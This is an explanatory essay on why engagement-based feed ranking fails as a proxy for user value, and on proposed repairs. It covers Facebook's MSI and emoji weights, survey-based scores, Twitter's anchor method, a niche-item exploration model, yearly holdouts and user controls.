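MSI failed in both of the ways a proxy can. It was misspecified, since it made no distinction between insults and condolences. It was also subject to Goodhart's law, as people who wanted an audience learned what scored well.

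### Repairing the repair

One fix that Facebook's researchers proposed was to weaken a ranking term that promoted posts the model expected to collect comments and shares as they passed from person to person. Weakening it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content in tests, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When the team asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but an internal memo recorded the condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had presented MSI (meaningful social interactions) two years earlier as a way to improve wellbeing, but it was now unwilling to accept a material loss of MSI to reduce harm.

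*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to trace a similar history for the "angry" emoji. Facebook counted the reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, then cut it to zero that September. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Reason objects that "love" carried the same extra weight and that people used it about 25 times as often. This is a good argument against the idea that anger dominated the whole feed, but the extra weight could still raise the ranking of posts that made people angry. After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change.

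Some repairs failed because of arithmetic. Facebook halved the scores of posts it judged harmful, but scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few reached a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Facebook's spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said that the company had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to deal with this. He was right about the exploitation, but it means that people with the authority to change a formula need to revise it constantly. In 2020 the formula itself limited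 that authority. In 2021, Facebook removed the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

### Survey answers in the score

A platform can avoid guessing what a comment means by asking a small random sample of viewers what they think of an item. It then adds a model's prediction of everyone else's answers to the ranking score:

$$\text{new score}(u,i)=\text{old score}(u,i)+w_S\,P(\text{good answer}\mid u,i)$$

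People tend to choose the top of any scale, so one version of YouTube's satisfaction survey offered five options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of "good" between them.

Meta has published more detail about its survey model for Facebook Reels. The model is a light layer on top of the main ranking system. Its inputs are that system's predictions of user behaviour and some features of the video and the viewer. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Both the ratings and the engagement results are good, though the ratings presumably came from the same question whose answers the model was trained to predict.

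Meta collects thousands of survey answers a day, but these cover only a tiny share of the videos people watch, and the people who answer may be unusual. Meta gives some answers more weight to make up for people who don't reply, but this corrects only for differences that appear in its data. If people who are fed up with the feed skip the survey, and otherwise look just like those who answer, the model won't account for their annoyance.

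Relying on behavioural inputs also means that the model can't distinguish between users who behave the same way but feel differently. Two people might both watch make-up videos to the end every night. One enjoys them and would rate them five out of five, while the other feels worse afterwards and would rate them one. If the inputs for both are identical, the model predicts about three for both. It can learn that make-up videos get worse ratings than their watch time suggests and rank them lower for everyone, but it can't learn which of the two viewers wants fewer.

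One platform reported a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation. Even a weak prediction is useful when there are thousands of videos to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the top 1% of videos by predicted answer would get real answers averaging 0.53 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 if the predictions were perfect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest caution, because rare but enormous errors could wipe out the gain among the videos with the very highest predicted answers.

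The prediction also has to carry enough weight in the ranking to change what users see. Meta says that videos with a high predicted interest get a "modest boost". It also says that every use of the model it deployed improved retention, so it is unclear what Meta would do with a survey model that pleased users but reduced their visits.

When a platform ranks posts by users' answers to a survey question, whoever writes the question also chooses the goal. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion of posts. Ranking by survey answers can still have good effects. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their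 time, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

### Anchoring on one trusted signal

Surveys reach few people, but platforms have abundant data on clicks, replies and retweets. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues try to infer what users value from these actions by relating them to one action whose meaning is clear, which they call an *anchor*. Their anchor on Twitter was pressing "See less often" on a notification, which they assumed nobody does to a notification they value.

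A simplified version shows how this works. Let $V=1$ if the user values a notification and $A=1$ if the user presses the button, and assume that half of all notifications have value. Every press then comes from the worthless half. If people press the button on a share $a$ of worthless notifications, the overall rate of presses is $a/2$. Among notifications that prompted some behaviour $b$, such as a retweet, the rate is $a$ times the share of them that are worthless. Dividing one rate by the other removes $a$ and gives

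$$P(V=1\mid b)=1-\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{2\,P(A=1)}$$

Suppose people press the button on 1% of all notifications but only 0.2% of those they retweet. The probability that they value a retweeted notification is then 1 − 0.2/2 = 90%, which engineers can calculate without deciding how much a retweet should count.

If people press the button on 3% of the notifications they open, however, the formula gives −50%, which is impossible. This happened at Twitter. Almost every behaviour came out negative in the simplest model, because people usually look at something before they reject it, so opening a notification makes a press more likely whatever the notification is worth. Milli and colleagues therefore let clicking and opening affect the chance of a press directly. With that change, fitted to three days of data from millions of users, the model gave sensible values:

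| Behaviour | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it | 65% |
| Watching its video | 77% |
| Following its link | 84% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The method depends on three formal assumptions about the anchor. A press must give information about value whatever else the user did, must not cause any of the other behaviours, and must mean the same thing whichever behaviours led to it. The last two are plausible for a button that people press when they have made up their minds.

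The corrected model also requires an estimate of how often people open notifications they value. To get one, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that none of the random ones had value and half of the chosen ones did. This makes the definition of value depend on the algorithm's choices. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the method would treat some of those clicks as evidence that users valued what it chose. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call the estimate a heuristic.

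A more basic doubt concerns people who never press the button. Someone who replies in a rage, or can't stop reading about a celebrity's divorce, may not want to see less of it at the time. The anchor records only deliberate rejection, so it misses temptation that the user doesn't resist. In the model, a reply counts as strong evidence of value, although the same paper gives the angry reply as an example of engagement without value. People can also press such buttons tactically, for instance to bury an opponent's posts.

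The researchers chose not to judge their measure by engagement because they wanted to measure something else. They checked whether it put the behaviours in a sensible order. They also listed further tests that would give much stronger evidence of whether it works, such as whether it predicts survey answers and whether more users complain or quit once a platform ranks by it.

### Large gains at a small cost

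Companies might resist a better goal because they expect to lose engagement. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, describe a case in which a company would lose almost none.

In the model, a platform shows a user two items in each round, and the user picks one or neither. A popular item is worth 1 to everybody. A niche item is worth $(1-p)/p$ to a small share $p$ of people, its fans, and −1 to everyone else, so its average value is zero. Picking neither is worth zero. Every option gets a random bonus or penalty in each round, so people's choices vary. Engagement is the share of rounds in which the user picks something.

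People offered two popular items pick one 84.5% of the time. If one of the two is niche instead, people who aren't fans of the niche item pick something only 75.5% of the time. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore never show a niche item if fans are rare enough, so it never finds out who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one niche item and one popular one, then switching to two popular ones when the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan of the niche. Someone who isn't a fan passes over the niche item 91% of the time, so their trial lasts about 1.1 rounds on average. Engagement is 10.6% lower during the trial. For a platform that looks about a hundred rounds ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), total engagement falls by 0.12%, while average user value rises by 53.4%.

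That average combines a very large gain for a few users with a slight loss for the rest. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, each fan values a niche item at 999. Spread over all users, the fans' gain comes to about 1 per round, which is large next to the 1.86 that the all-popular feed provides. The result also depends on fans being scarce. By the model's formulas, once fans make up more than about 0.6% of users, trying niche items raises engagement too, so a company maximising engagement would do it anyway. In simulations where tastes were less extreme and the platform didn't know them in advance, value still rose substantially with little loss of engagement when enthusiasm was concentrated in few enough people.

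The model assumes that users always pick what is truly best for them, so it cannot represent someone who watches on impulse and regrets it. It addresses a real but different fault, a recommender's failure to discover what someone would love. Ordinary engineering can correct some of this failure, as Netflix's updates did when they moved viewing from hits to moderately popular titles.

There is a more general reason to expect the first repairs to be cheap. At the top of a smooth hill, a small step sideways hardly changes your height. If a feed maximises engagement and the company moves it a distance $d$ towards what users value, then

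$$\text{engagement lost}\approx k\,d^2,\qquad \text{value gained}\approx g\,d$$

for some constants $k$ and $g$. Halving the step halves the gain but quarters the cost. This fits what happened when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. It also implies that the cost of going further rises faster than the benefit, so a company that stops at the free improvements may leave much of the harm in place.

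### Long-run holdouts

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues, lets each platform decide how to pursue long-term value and focuses on making it prove the results through year-long holdouts, in which some users stay on a frozen design. The platform would compare these users with everyone else on retention, self-reported experience, and measures of harm. The holdout group would include extra minors and very heavy users, so that averaging wouldn't hide harm to them. Auditors would have to check the frozen version, because a company could let that version's models go stale to make the current product look good.

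A platform would pass if users who received the year's changes were more satisfied than users who did not, no worse off on the harm measures and no more likely to have left. Parts of this test already exist, such as Facebook's nearly ad-free group and the Netflix holdback. Twitter also kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. None of these gave the public a yearly, audited figure for how users were doing.

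A yearly holdout compares this year's feed with last year's, so a company whose feed already does harm can pass the test by leaving the feed unchanged.

### Controls that users set

The report also proposes that platforms offer a choice of recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and honour what users say they do and don't want to see. The number of people who use such controls is a misleading way to judge them because it depends on the default setting. According to a Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when the setting was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people want their like counts hidden. An internal study also found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

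A better test is whether people who ask for less of something still see less of it weeks later, and whether they are glad they asked. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts, though one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find. The European Commission has complained that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working, which suggests that some controls would fail the first part of the test. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a more ambitious trial, in which outside researchers and Meta employees adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their feedback over several months.

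### Required measurement of outcomes

For countries outside the United States, where free-speech law is less of an obstacle, Moehring and colleagues would also require platforms to measure harm to vulnerable groups and publish the results. To study overuse, for instance, a platform could combine records of late-night use with survey questions about sleep and regret. The requirement would succeed if the published harm fell and surveys by outsiders showed the same fall.

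Meta has run surveys like this for years. In one, it asked users whether they had seen bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week. In another, it asked minors about hate speech and unwanted sexual advances, and those results became public only through lawsuits. Regulators in Britain and Australia now run their own user surveys, which require no data from the companies.

A platform could turn a published figure into a target by training its ranking on the official questions until the answers improved and nothing else did. To prevent this, outsiders would need to choose at least some of the questions, change them from time to time, and keep the answers out of the ranking. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people came close to such a check, because it asked about wellbeing while the feed maximised MSI. It found no improvement, but Facebook kept the result private and continued to use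 MSI.
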